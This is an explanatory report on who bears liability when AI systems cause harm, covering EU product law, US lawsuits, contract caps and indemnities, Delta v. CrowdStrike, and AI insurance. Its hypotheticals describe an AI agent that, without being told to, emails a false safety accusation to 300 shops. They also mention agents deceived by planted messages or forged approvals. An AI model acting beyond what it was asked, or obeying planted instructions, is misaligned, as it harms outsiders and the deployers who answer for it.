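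A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The test takes account of a product's ability to keep learning, and under the directive's preamble a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a developer that tells everyone its model makes mistakes may have a good defence against the deployer but a poor one against the tenant.

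The tenant could claim from more than one company. The developer made the model, which seems to count as a component of the heating agent, and the maker of a defective component is liable if that component makes the whole product defective. The Munich company may also count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes businesses that develop a product for their own use. If the developer is outside the EU, the tenant can also claim from the model's importer or the developer's authorised representative.

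Each liable company can owe her the full amount. A fraudster's part in the accident would not reduce that amount, so a deployer or developer could not avoid liability by blaming a planted message. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the larger product. It would argue that the Munich company should have set a maximum water temperature, a strong argument if the model itself behaved as well as anyone could expect.

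Manufacturers also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but not merely because they were unaware of it themselves. It is unclear how this defence applies to a model that everyone knows to be unpredictable. The developer could not have predicted the exact mistake, but it surely knew that mistakes of this sort happen.

The directive also makes the tenant's case easier to prove. Once she has a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and if they refuse, it must presume that the product was defective. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her harm, without explaining how the model works. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

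### What the European rules leave out

Only natural persons can claim compensation, though an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. The directive also covers only certain losses:

| What the AI system does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Scalds a tenant | Yes |
| Causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Ruins a laptop that its owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
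| Ruins a company's stock | No |
| Deletes family photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them for free |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No |
| Loses someone's savings through a bad investment | No |
| Rejects job applicants because of their race | No |
| Leaks medical records | No |

Other laws may cover the last few losses. For example, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for privacy breaches, and national laws prohibit discrimination. But the EU dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so people who suffer purely financial losses depend mostly on ordinary national law.

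The directive treats software as a product but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. This could also limit many AI claims, because much model output is information. An agent that sets a boiler to a dangerous temperature is clearly acting as software. A chatbot that tells a patient to take ten times the right dose is harder to classify. The developer would compare the answer to a mistake in a medical book, while the patient would argue that defective software produced it. Courts will have to decide.

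Neither a contract nor a cap in national law can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. This protects the tenant completely but does little for the Munich company. After paying her, the company may seek recourse from the developer "in accordance with national law", and the developer will then rely on the contract in its defence.

The directive's one explicit rule about such contracts allows a manufacturer to waive recourse against a small software firm whose component it uses. The directive does not prohibit large companies from agreeing to the same waiver, but a deployer could reasonably argue that large developers cannot obtain one, since otherwise the rule would be unnecessary.

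### The United States: three tests of who is responsible

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether a software company can be held liable to people its customers reject. Employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, and the case now includes claims that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. The applicants had no say in the contracts between Workday and the employers.

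Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. The court also refused to treat it as an employment agency but allowed the case to continue. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make it their legal "agent", meaning someone who acts for another.

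On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law and a federal disability law go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's law could protect applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters.

Workday denies that its tools discriminate or make hiring decisions. On 10 November it asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer switches on and configures the features (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). This is the familiar argument that the deployer controls the use, but Workday built the tool to screen applicants,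 so it could foresee that employers would use it that way. The hearing is on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, including product-liability claims over the design of the app. The judge distinguished that design from the ideas the chatbots expressed, much like the European distinction between software and information.

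The claim against Google matters more to model developers. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology, and the judge accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case established only that such a claim can survive a motion to dismiss.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute would therefore bar Air Canada's argument. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another company was at fault, so a deployer and a developer can still blame each other. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

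### A $2 million judgment against the retailer

Suppose the retailer uses an AI agent to read complaints about coats. Several shoppers mention a rash. The agent wrongly concludes that a small manufacturer's zips contain a toxic metal and emails a safety warning to 300 other shops, though nobody told it to contact them. Coat makers cancel their zip orders, and the zip manufacturer, which has no contract with the retailer or the AI developer, sues the retailer and wins $2 million.

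The retailer pays the person falsely accused, then seeks reimbursement from the developer, whose indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised accurate output, so a false accusation is not by itself a breach of contract. Under Anthropic's terms, the retailer will probably recover nothing.

The deployer has a better chance of recovering its loss under OpenAI's documentation warranty. Suppose the documentation said that the agent would ask for approval before emailing anyone outside the company, and this feature failed. OpenAI would have broken its warranty, but it would argue that the $2 million judgment the deployer owes to an outsider is a consequential loss, which the contract excludes. If an arbitrator instead treated the judgment as a direct loss, the contract's liability cap would apply.

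| Retailer's position | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|
| The developer broke no promise, or the loss is consequential | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Broken promise and direct loss, after four months of fees | $80,000 | $1,920,000 |
| Broken promise and direct loss, after twelve months of fees | $240,000 | $1,760,000 |

In the best of these cases, the retailer recovers 12% of what it paid. It could get more from OpenAI by proving gross negligence, which lifts the cap, but one badly judged email is unlikely to be enough.

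The retailer might also seek a contribution on the ground that the developer was itself liable to the zip manufacturer. If a court held the developer 60% responsible and the two companies had no contract, the retailer could recover $1.2 million. But the 1978 Act in England leaves in place contract terms that regulate or exclude contribution, and the developer would argue that its cap is such a term. Signing the contract could therefore leave the retailer at least $960,000 worse off than having no contract.

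### When the bill comes back

If the zip manufacturer instead sues the developer, perhaps because the developer has more money, and wins the same $2 million, the retailer would still have to pay. It has promised to indemnify the developer, and that promise has no cap.

| | OpenAI (May 2025 agreement) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a claim under the indemnity | The retailer's application, content (including output) or breach | The retailer's inputs or breach of the usage rules |
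| Does the false warning qualify? | Almost certainly | Arguably |

| Likely bill for the retailer | $2 million plus OpenAI's legal costs | Anything from nothing to $2 million plus Anthropic's legal costs |

Under OpenAI's wording, the email is output from the retailer's application, so the indemnity covers the claim on two grounds. If OpenAI spent $400,000 on lawyers, the retailer would owe $2.4 million. The retailer would have been better off if it had been sued itself, because it could have controlled the defence and perhaps recovered something under the cap. Its best argument is that the indemnity should not cover OpenAI's own negligence, and courts often read such clauses narrowly.

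Anthropic would have to connect the claim to the retailer's inputs. The agent was reading complaints the retailer had supplied, but those complaints mentioned a rash, not a toxic metal, so the retailer could argue that the accusation came from the model. Anthropic might respond that the false warning broke its usage rules and that the retailer is responsible for all activity under its account. The indemnity has an exception for Anthropic's misconduct or breach, but careless training does not clearly count as either.

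If the retailer has only $500,000 and goes bankrupt, the developer must pay the remaining $1.5 million of the judgment. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about what small deployers do with their agents than about what large ones do.

Dividing liability this way can seriously reduce safety by leaving the developer without enough reason to fix a weakness. Suppose the same weakness leads to ten such judgments a year, each against a different retailer of this size, and the developer could remove it for $3 million. The repair would prevent $20 million of harm. If the outsiders sue the retailers, the developer owes at most $2.4 million under the caps, and more likely nothing. If they sue the developer and the retailers can pay, the retailers must reimburse it in full under the indemnities.

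European product law would not necessarily block the indemnity. If the Strasbourg tenant recovered her €80,000 from the developer, she would have been paid in full, which is what the ban on contracting out of liability is meant to protect. The developer could then claim reimbursement from the Munich company under the indemnity, unless another law made that clause unenforceable.

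## When will the law set a liability cap aside?

Courts enforce most liability caps between businesses, but they make exceptions when the stronger side imposed an unfair cap or when the company relying on the cap behaved too badly to deserve it. Whether a deployer can use either exception depends largely on which law governs its contract.

### Britain: is the cap reasonable?

Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that sells on its own standard terms can limit its liability for breach of contract only if the limit is reasonable. Limits on liability for negligence must also be reasonable, and no contract can limit liability for negligently causing death or injury.

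The company relying on the limit must prove that the limit was reasonable when the two sides signed, given what they knew or should have known. If the limit is a fixed sum, the court considers whether the company could afford to pay more and whether it could have bought insurance. The court also considers the two sides' relative bargaining strength and whether the customer knew about the limit.

In *St Albans v. ICL*, a city council bought software to run a local tax. The software overstated the population by almost 3,000, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge refused to enforce the cap because ICL was much the stronger party, had £50 million of insurance and could not justify limiting its liability to £100,000. In 1996 the Court of Appeal reduced the damages but agreed that the cap was unenforceable.

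Five years later the same court upheld a cap in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson*. Watford, which sold computer products, had paid about £105,000 for a software system and claimed £5.5 million when the system performed badly. Sanderson's terms excluded indirect losses and capped liability for other losses at the price paid. The two companies had similar bargaining power, Watford had negotiated a lower price, and it used similar exclusions with its own customers. The court thought experienced businesses were the best judges of whether their bargain was fair.

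The court upheld Sanderson's cap even though it covered only about 2% of the claimed loss, while the cap that failed in *St Albans* covered almost 8%. The judges evidently cared more about how the parties had reached the figure than about how much of the loss it covered.

A British deployer that clicked to accept an AI developer's terms resembles St Albans more than Watford, since it negotiated nothing and the developer is far richer. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with British deployers apply Irish law. The 1977 Act overrides a choice of foreign law only if the seller imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the Act, and a company that sells to Europe through Dublin has an ordinary reason to choose Irish law. Ireland has no equally broad test for service contracts between businesses.

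This disadvantages British software firms that build on these models. If a firm sells refund agents to shops on its own standard terms, an English court may strike down the cap on its liability to the shops, while the cap on the developer's liability to the firm is probably enforceable under Irish law.

### The EU: unfair terms about data

Article 13 of the EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, protects businesses of any size from unfair terms, but only terms about data access and use or about liability for breaking data-related obligations. In these terms, a company cannot limit its liability for gross negligence or deliberate acts. The Act also presumes that a term is unfair if it "inappropriately" limits liability or remedies, so the company that wrote the term has to justify it.

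A customer gets this protection only if it tried to negotiate the term and failed. A deployer that clicks "accept" without objecting may therefore lose it. Deployers would be wise to ask for a higher cap by email before accepting, even if they expect a refusal.

If thieves steal a German retailer's chat records because the developer was grossly careless with them, the retailer has a good argument that the cap does not apply. If the model instead generates a wrong answer, such as that shoppers have 90 days to return a coat, Article 13 probably won't help the retailer, because the loss doesn't come from a broken promise about data.

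### The United States: unfairness and misconduct

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. California law governs both developers' contracts with deployers outside Europe, and courts applying it look for an unfair process, such as hidden terms or the lack of any real choice, and an unfairly harsh result. The worse one is, the less the customer has to show of the other.

Businesses rarely persuade a court that a contract term is unconscionable, but a farming company did in *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982). It had bought a machine for sorting tomatoes by weight that could not handle the harvest. The seller's form disclaimed all warranties and excluded consequential loss. A California appeal court refused to enforce either clause, partly because nobody had pointed them out to the buyer, and partly because it thought no buyer would expect a mass-produced machine to come without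 an enforceable performance standard.

A deployer could say the same about a model that comes with no promise of accuracy. The comparison has limits, because a tomato sorter does only one job and the farmers had no experience with such machines. Businesses that buy AI generally know that it makes mistakes, and the contracts contain repeated warnings about them.

Misconduct can also defeat a cap. California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule also covers clauses that merely limit damages for wilful injury, but it left companies free to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. California courts also generally refuse to enforce advance releases from liability for gross negligence.

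New York is more favourable to vendors. Its highest court has described gross negligence as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing", and even when a vendor's conduct is that bad, the court sets aside only clauses that exclude liability entirely or limit it to a nominal sum. A New York court might therefore enforce the invented retailer's $240,000 cap.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The most important current test of a software vendor's liability cap is Delta Air Lines' lawsuit in Georgia against the security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one crash brings down the whole computer. Delta Air Lines (2024) alleges that the update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide and reached Delta's machines even though the airline had not enabled automatic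 updates.

Delta cancelled 7,000 flights, affecting about 1.3 million customers, and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta took five days to recover, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. Delta claims losses of more than $500 million. Gizmodo reports $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, offset by $50 million in fuel savings.

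Delta's June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike limits liability and excludes consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to limit any award to "single-digit-millions", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also blame the slow recovery on Delta's old systems and its refusal of help. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice.

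Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. CrowdStrike filed its own federal suit, asking the court to rule that it owed Delta only what the contract provided, according to ASIS International. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss Delta's case.

| Delta's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Goes ahead |
| Computer trespass | Goes ahead |
| Fraud | Dismissed at least for statements before 30 June 2022 |
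| Product liability | Delta had withdrawn it |
| Deceptive business practices | Delta had withdrawn it |

CRN and Transportation Today report that the judge dismissed the fraud claim, while ch-aviation reports that she dismissed only parts of it. ch-aviation's account seems more likely, because the passage the outlets quote concerns statements made before the contract, and Delta also complains about sales pitches at its renewals in 2023 and 2024. Delta's claims for breach of contract and trespass to property were probably also allowed to proceed, since AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that most of the claims survived.

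On gross negligence, the judge relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the error, and on the CrowdStrike president's admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong". But she was applying what she called the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss, so Delta still has to prove its case.

The judge was less sympathetic to Delta's attempts to escape the contract. Under Georgia's economic loss rule, a company generally cannot recover contractual losses by suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Delta argued that applying the rule would go against what both sides had intended. She replied that both were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have written their contract to avoid the rule.

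Gross negligence therefore matters mainly because proving it could lift the cap. Joseph Swanson, a lawyer quoted by TechTarget, thought the contract probably makes an exception for gross negligence, which would let Delta claim more than a few million dollars. Delta might still have to show that its lost revenue was not an excluded consequential loss.

In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that it and Delta were still gathering evidence and that it could not estimate what it might lose. It had offered some other customers settlements, which its insurance fully covered. That quarter it recorded $18.1 million of expenses related to the incident, after insurance. Those expenses include investor lawsuits and government inquiries, but they exceed the most CrowdStrike says it could owe Delta.

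### Can releasing an unpredictable model be grossly negligent?

Delta Air Lines uses Georgia law's definition of gross negligence, which is a failure to take even the slight care that careless people of common sense would take. CrowdStrike's update could well meet that definition because, if Delta is right, one test would have caught the error. But if a model accepts one forged refund approval in 5,000, one test has only a 0.02% chance of revealing the problem. A developer that runs 100,000 tests and misses a different problem has clearly taken more than slight care.

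A developer's inability to list every failure in advance can't by itself make a release grossly negligent, or every release of a language model would be. A deployer would have a stronger argument if it challenged how the developer released the model. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike skipped basic tests, updated everyone at once and had no way to reverse the update. An AI developer can avoid all three faults by testing a new model, sending it a small share of requests first and keeping the old version available. If it did none of this and replaced the model behind thousands of refund agents overnight, its conduct would be much like what Delta alleges of CrowdStrike.

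Hiding a known weakness is also risky for the developer. Suppose a developer's tests show that an agent repeats orders when a supplier's website is slow, but the developer hides the results because a competitor is about to launch. The retailer with 30 identical orders has a strong case, since a warning would have been easy to give. If the developer had published the results, the retailer could have set a daily limit, and its case would be much weaker. Publishing a model's failures can therefore protect a developer against claims by its customers, even though it may help an outsider prove that the harm was foreseeable.

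Delta's trespass claim is less useful to deployers. CrowdStrike changed software on Delta's own computers, but a developer that updates a model usually changes only what runs on its own or a cloud company's machines. An agent installed on a deployer's computers might be an exception.

The governing law's view of gross negligence matters most to Anthropic's deployers, because OpenAI's contract already makes an exception for it.

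### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would deal directly with caps in AI contracts. It would make developers liable for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. For such a defect, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

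The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in an AI system, so a developer could not argue that surprising behaviour was never part of the design. But a person suing over an unsafe design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That alternative could be difficult to find for a model that nobody fully understands.

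A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement from it. That right would often be worthless, because the deployer would have it only when the developer had no money or was hard to sue.

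Section 201 would bar a developer's contract with a deployer from including any term that waives rights, rules out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers. Courts could not enforce such a term. The rule would most clearly affect arbitration clauses and bans on class actions. A cap of twelve months' fees might survive, since the bill doesn't define an unreasonable limit.

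It is also unclear how much section 201 would help a deployer recover its own losses. The bill defines harm to include financial injury and counts companies as persons, but it lets only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue under it. A retailer would therefore have to sue under state law and argue that section 201 voids the cap there too. The section's reference to "applicable State law" supports that argument.

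The bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, so it could disrupt contracts that developers have already priced. It would also leave stronger state protections in place. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

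A rival bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would give some developers immunity from civil liability if they met certain conditions. Steptoe listed this bill as "Introduced" too. The 2025 draft covered AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use for their clients, and it required developers to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defence against injury claims. It did not become law that year.

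### Do businesses need protection from caps?

Supporters of such laws argue that caps let the stronger party shift risks it controls onto the weaker one. The contracts partly support this argument. Most customers click to accept terms they cannot change, and OpenAI's terms require the deployer to indemnify the company, without a cap, for output the deployer could not predict.

But most customers accept caps even when they can negotiate, as Legal Evolution's figures showed. Delta's contract contained a cap, even though its lawyers seem to have had some influence over the terms, which named the courts of Delta's home county and barred unauthorised "back doors" into Delta's systems. Customers with strong bargaining power seem to get exceptions and higher limits, but seldom get rid of the cap itself.

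Opponents of such laws reply that businesses can price risk, which is fair for an outage or a published error rate but not for a risk the seller conceals. Delta says it would never have agreed to CrowdStrike's way of updating the kernel if it had known about it. If that is true, Delta's size and legal skill did not help it judge whether the cap was a good deal. A deployer that cannot inspect a model's training or unpublished test results has the same problem.

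Opponents also warn that open-ended liability would keep smaller developers out of the market. One large judgment could destroy a start-up that a cap would have saved, and the AI LEAD Act makes no exception for small companies. CrowdStrike has kept growing while facing a $500 million claim, but it is large and insured, so its experience is weak evidence that a start-up could do the same. But far more small businesses buy access to models than train them, and a cap that protects a small developer may leave a small deployer with ruinous losses it can't recover.

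The British test handles this conflict better than either banning caps or giving developers immunity would. Courts consider a seller's resources, its access to insurance and whether the customer could negotiate, so a start-up may be able to keep a cap that a large developer could not justify. The word "unreasonably" in Section 201 would allow the same approach, but Congress would have to add these factors to the text if it wanted companies to know in advance which caps will hold.

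## Who insures what the contract leaves uncovered?

A business that cannot recover a loss from its supplier may be able to insure against it. The retailer whose shop went offline for six hours lost about $90,000 in profit and received $2,000 off its cloud bill. If it had held a policy that covered such outages, its insurer might have paid some of the rest.

### How insurance filled part of the cloud's gap

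Cyber insurance covers a business's own losses from a breach or outage, including lost profits, as well as claims by people whose data leaked. Technology errors and omissions insurance, which software companies buy, covers lawsuits over faulty software or services.

Insurers sold the first cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and low limits, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Over the next two decades, general liability policies excluded more and more digital losses, and a separate cyber insurance market grew to cover them. It became a multibillion-dollar business after breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax gave insurers enough loss data to set premiums.

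Unlike a cloud vendor, an insurer can base each customer's price on how much that customer could lose, so a company storing old payroll files doesn't have to pay for the cover that a company running an online checkout needs.

Much of this loss stays uninsured. Cyber policies usually cover lost profits only after a waiting period, so if the retailer's policy had an eight-hour wait, it would pay nothing for a six-hour outage. An insurer that does pay normally takes over its customer's right to sue the vendor, but the cap on the vendor's liability still applies. The insurer therefore has to set premiums that cover nearly the whole loss.

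AI adds another gap because, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, an agent can cause large losses without a security breach. When the retailer's agent placed the same $10,000 order 30 times, nobody had broken in and every system was running, so a typical cyber policy might not pay. Errors and omissions cover would not help much either, because the retailer sells coats and faces no lawsuit over its software.

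### Insurers start to exclude AI

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. If the retailer's agent sends an email falsely accusing a zip manufacturer, an ordinary general liability policy may well cover the claim, as it would if an employee had written the email. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, so insurers have charged nothing for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents, led the study. Critics cited in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* note that AIUC gains if businesses doubt their existing cover.

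Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard AI exclusions to general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose forms much of the industry uses, wrote three such exclusions, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) summarises.

| Form | What it excludes when the claim arises from generative AI |
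|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (CG 35 08, 2025) defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The definition depends on what a system can do, so a language model used only to adjust a boiler probably still counts. If the Munich heating company's accident happened in Ohio and its policy included CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay the scalded tenant's claim.

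Some insurers want to exclude more. W. R. Berkley has an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI in its policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. CSIS observes that a defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI was involved. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Nobody knows how many policies contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But approval does not require an insurer to use an exclusion, and AIG, which obtained approval, says it has no current plans to do so. No court has yet interpreted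 the exclusions in a leading case. Other insurers are covering AI explicitly, including CFC, which added such cover to seven product lines in June.

An exclusion added at renewal can also remove cover for earlier mistakes. Errors and omissions policies typically cover claims made during the policy period, regardless of when the mistake happened, as a policyholders' lawyer explains in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026). If a software firm's agent makes an error in 2026 and a customer sues in 2027, the 2027 policy normally applies. If the firm renewed for 2027 with an AI exclusion, it may have no cover under either policy.

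### Policies written for AI failures

A few insurers now sell cover for mistakes that developers disclaim liability for in their contracts. The table's information on Munich Re and Armilla comes from the insurers' own descriptions, and its information on AIUC comes from CSIS and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Seller | What triggers payment | Highest limit | Checks on the AI system |
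|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The model misses an agreed level of performance. A liability version covers lawsuits, for example over discrimination | Varies, but 15 million dollars or euros through its partner Mosaic | Reviews how the model was built and estimates its failure rate from past results |
| Armilla | A claim over a model's error, its harmful output or an agent's wrong action | $25 million | Independent certification of the system comes with each policy |
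| AIUC | Failures by an agent, including false statements, copied material and leaked data | $50 million | An audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. In one version, a developer guarantees its model's performance to customers, and Munich Re pays the customers if the model falls short. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a fraud detector whose developer promises it will catch every fraud. A firm selling refund agents could use the same arrangement to promise no more than one wrong decision in 1,000.

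These policies cover different losses. Armilla AI (2026) lists defamation among the claims it covers, so a policy with a high enough limit might pay the zip manufacturer's $2 million judgment against the retailer, who could recover little or none of it from the developer. But nearly everything on Armilla's list is a third party's claim or a regulator's investigation, so the policy probably wouldn't cover the $300,000 of unwanted stock. The version of aiSure that covers a business's own losses might pay for the stock if the retailer and Munich Re had agreed beforehand on how to measure ordering mistakes.

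Businesses that use another company's AI model may find insurance harder to get than those that build their own. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies developing or deploying their own models, according to CSIS. Those companies can let an underwriter inspect their training data and tests, but a deployer using ChatGPT cannot provide material that OpenAI has not shared with it.

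Buyers should also read the policy itself. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public marketing and filings, and they warn that the policies could pay for less than the marketing suggests. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, where a model gets worse as the world changes, but a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found no cases of it. Drift may go unreported, because a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat.

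### Too few claims to price from

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the expected loss, then adding its costs and a margin. For house fires, it can base the estimate on decades of claims, but none of the AI products that Leung and colleagues studied has a published claims record. The known losses also range from C$812 in the Air Canada case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so their average would be nearly useless.

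Old claims would quickly become less useful to insurers, because a deployer may replace its model twice before a lawsuit over the first one ends. Insurers also know little about what their customers do with AI. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, cited by CSIS, the market's trade association reported that underwriters collected little data on customers' AI use.

Test results can replace some of the missing claims data. Suppose an AI refund agent makes 20 mistakes in 20,000 test decisions. At that rate, a retailer with 120,000 refunds a year should expect 120 mistakes. If the average mistake costs $60, the expected loss is $7,200 a year. An insurer can price that risk fairly confidently, and Munich Re describes its AI cover as suited to frequent, small losses.

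The same tests reveal almost nothing about the one email in several million that leads to a $2 million judgment. For rare losses like that, insurers have to imagine scenarios and guess how likely they are. Zhu finds this encouraging, because cyber insurers worked this way before they had many claims. But those insurers kept their early coverage limits very low, and the market took about twenty years to mature.

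### One model, a thousand claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It should expect ten claims a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be close to that, and the chance of 20 or more claims is about 0.3%.

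Now suppose all 1,000 deployers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that costs each of them $1 million. Each deployer's risk and the insurer's expected cost are unchanged.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 0.004% | 99% |
| Loss to expect about once in 100 years | $18 million | $1 billion |

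The insurer must hold enough money in reserve to pay claims in a bad year. If investors want an 8% annual return on that money, a $20 million reserve for independent losses costs $1.6 million a year, and each deployer pays about $11,600 a year for its cover. A $1 billion reserve costs $80 million a year, which raises the premium to $90,000. Few businesses would pay that much to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

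Real deployers fall between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply more than 80% of deployments. If the three split 80% equally, a fault at one of them could reach about 267 of the 1,000 deployers and cost $267 million. If only one in ten of those deployers used the model in a way that exposed the fault, the cost would be about $27 million. Developers also offer several models that fail in different ways, and many software firms keep a second developer's model as a backup.

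A cloud outage is also a shared failure, but CyberCube's highest estimate of insured losses from the October 2025 AWS outage was well below the $1 billion in this example. Insurers could absorb the losses partly because the outage was obvious and ended within a day. Customers with backups knew when to use them, and waiting periods excluded many short interruptions from claims.

A faulty model may appear to work normally for weeks, and the retailer has no reason to switch to its backup until someone notices that the refunds are wrong. People harmed by the model can also sue years later. Leung and colleagues call the dependence on a few models a new problem for insurance. That seems slightly too strong, since CrowdStrike's faulty update also hit thousands of businesses at once, but it is harder to put an upper limit on the losses from a model.

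Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that covers this build-up of losses across an insurer's customers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the model's developer for now. That would protect insurers, but deployers would have no cover for the failures they can do least about, and the developer's contract also leaves them with those losses. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would still have to show that the fault lay in the model rather than in the deployer's instructions, which is as hard for an insurer as for anyone else.

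For very large shared losses, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, like the one it created for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Private insurers would cover losses up to a threshold, and the government would cover losses above it. Such a scheme needs a clear rule for what counts as a single event, which is easier to write for a bombing than for a model that gives bad advice to thousands of businesses over a month.

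### Could insurers set the standards?

OpenAI requires "appropriate" oversight but leaves the details to the deployer. An insurer could be more specific, for example by refusing to cover a refund agent unless a person approves payments above $100 and the retailer keeps its logs for a year. The insurer would have good reason to choose rules that work, because it pays claims when they fail, and it could learn which rules work from the claims of many deployers.

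Insurers have helped set safety standards before. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk, and its mark became a condition of insurance and later part of the law. Trout and colleagues also cite a project that used malpractice claims to develop safer practices for anaesthetists, which reduced deaths and premiums.

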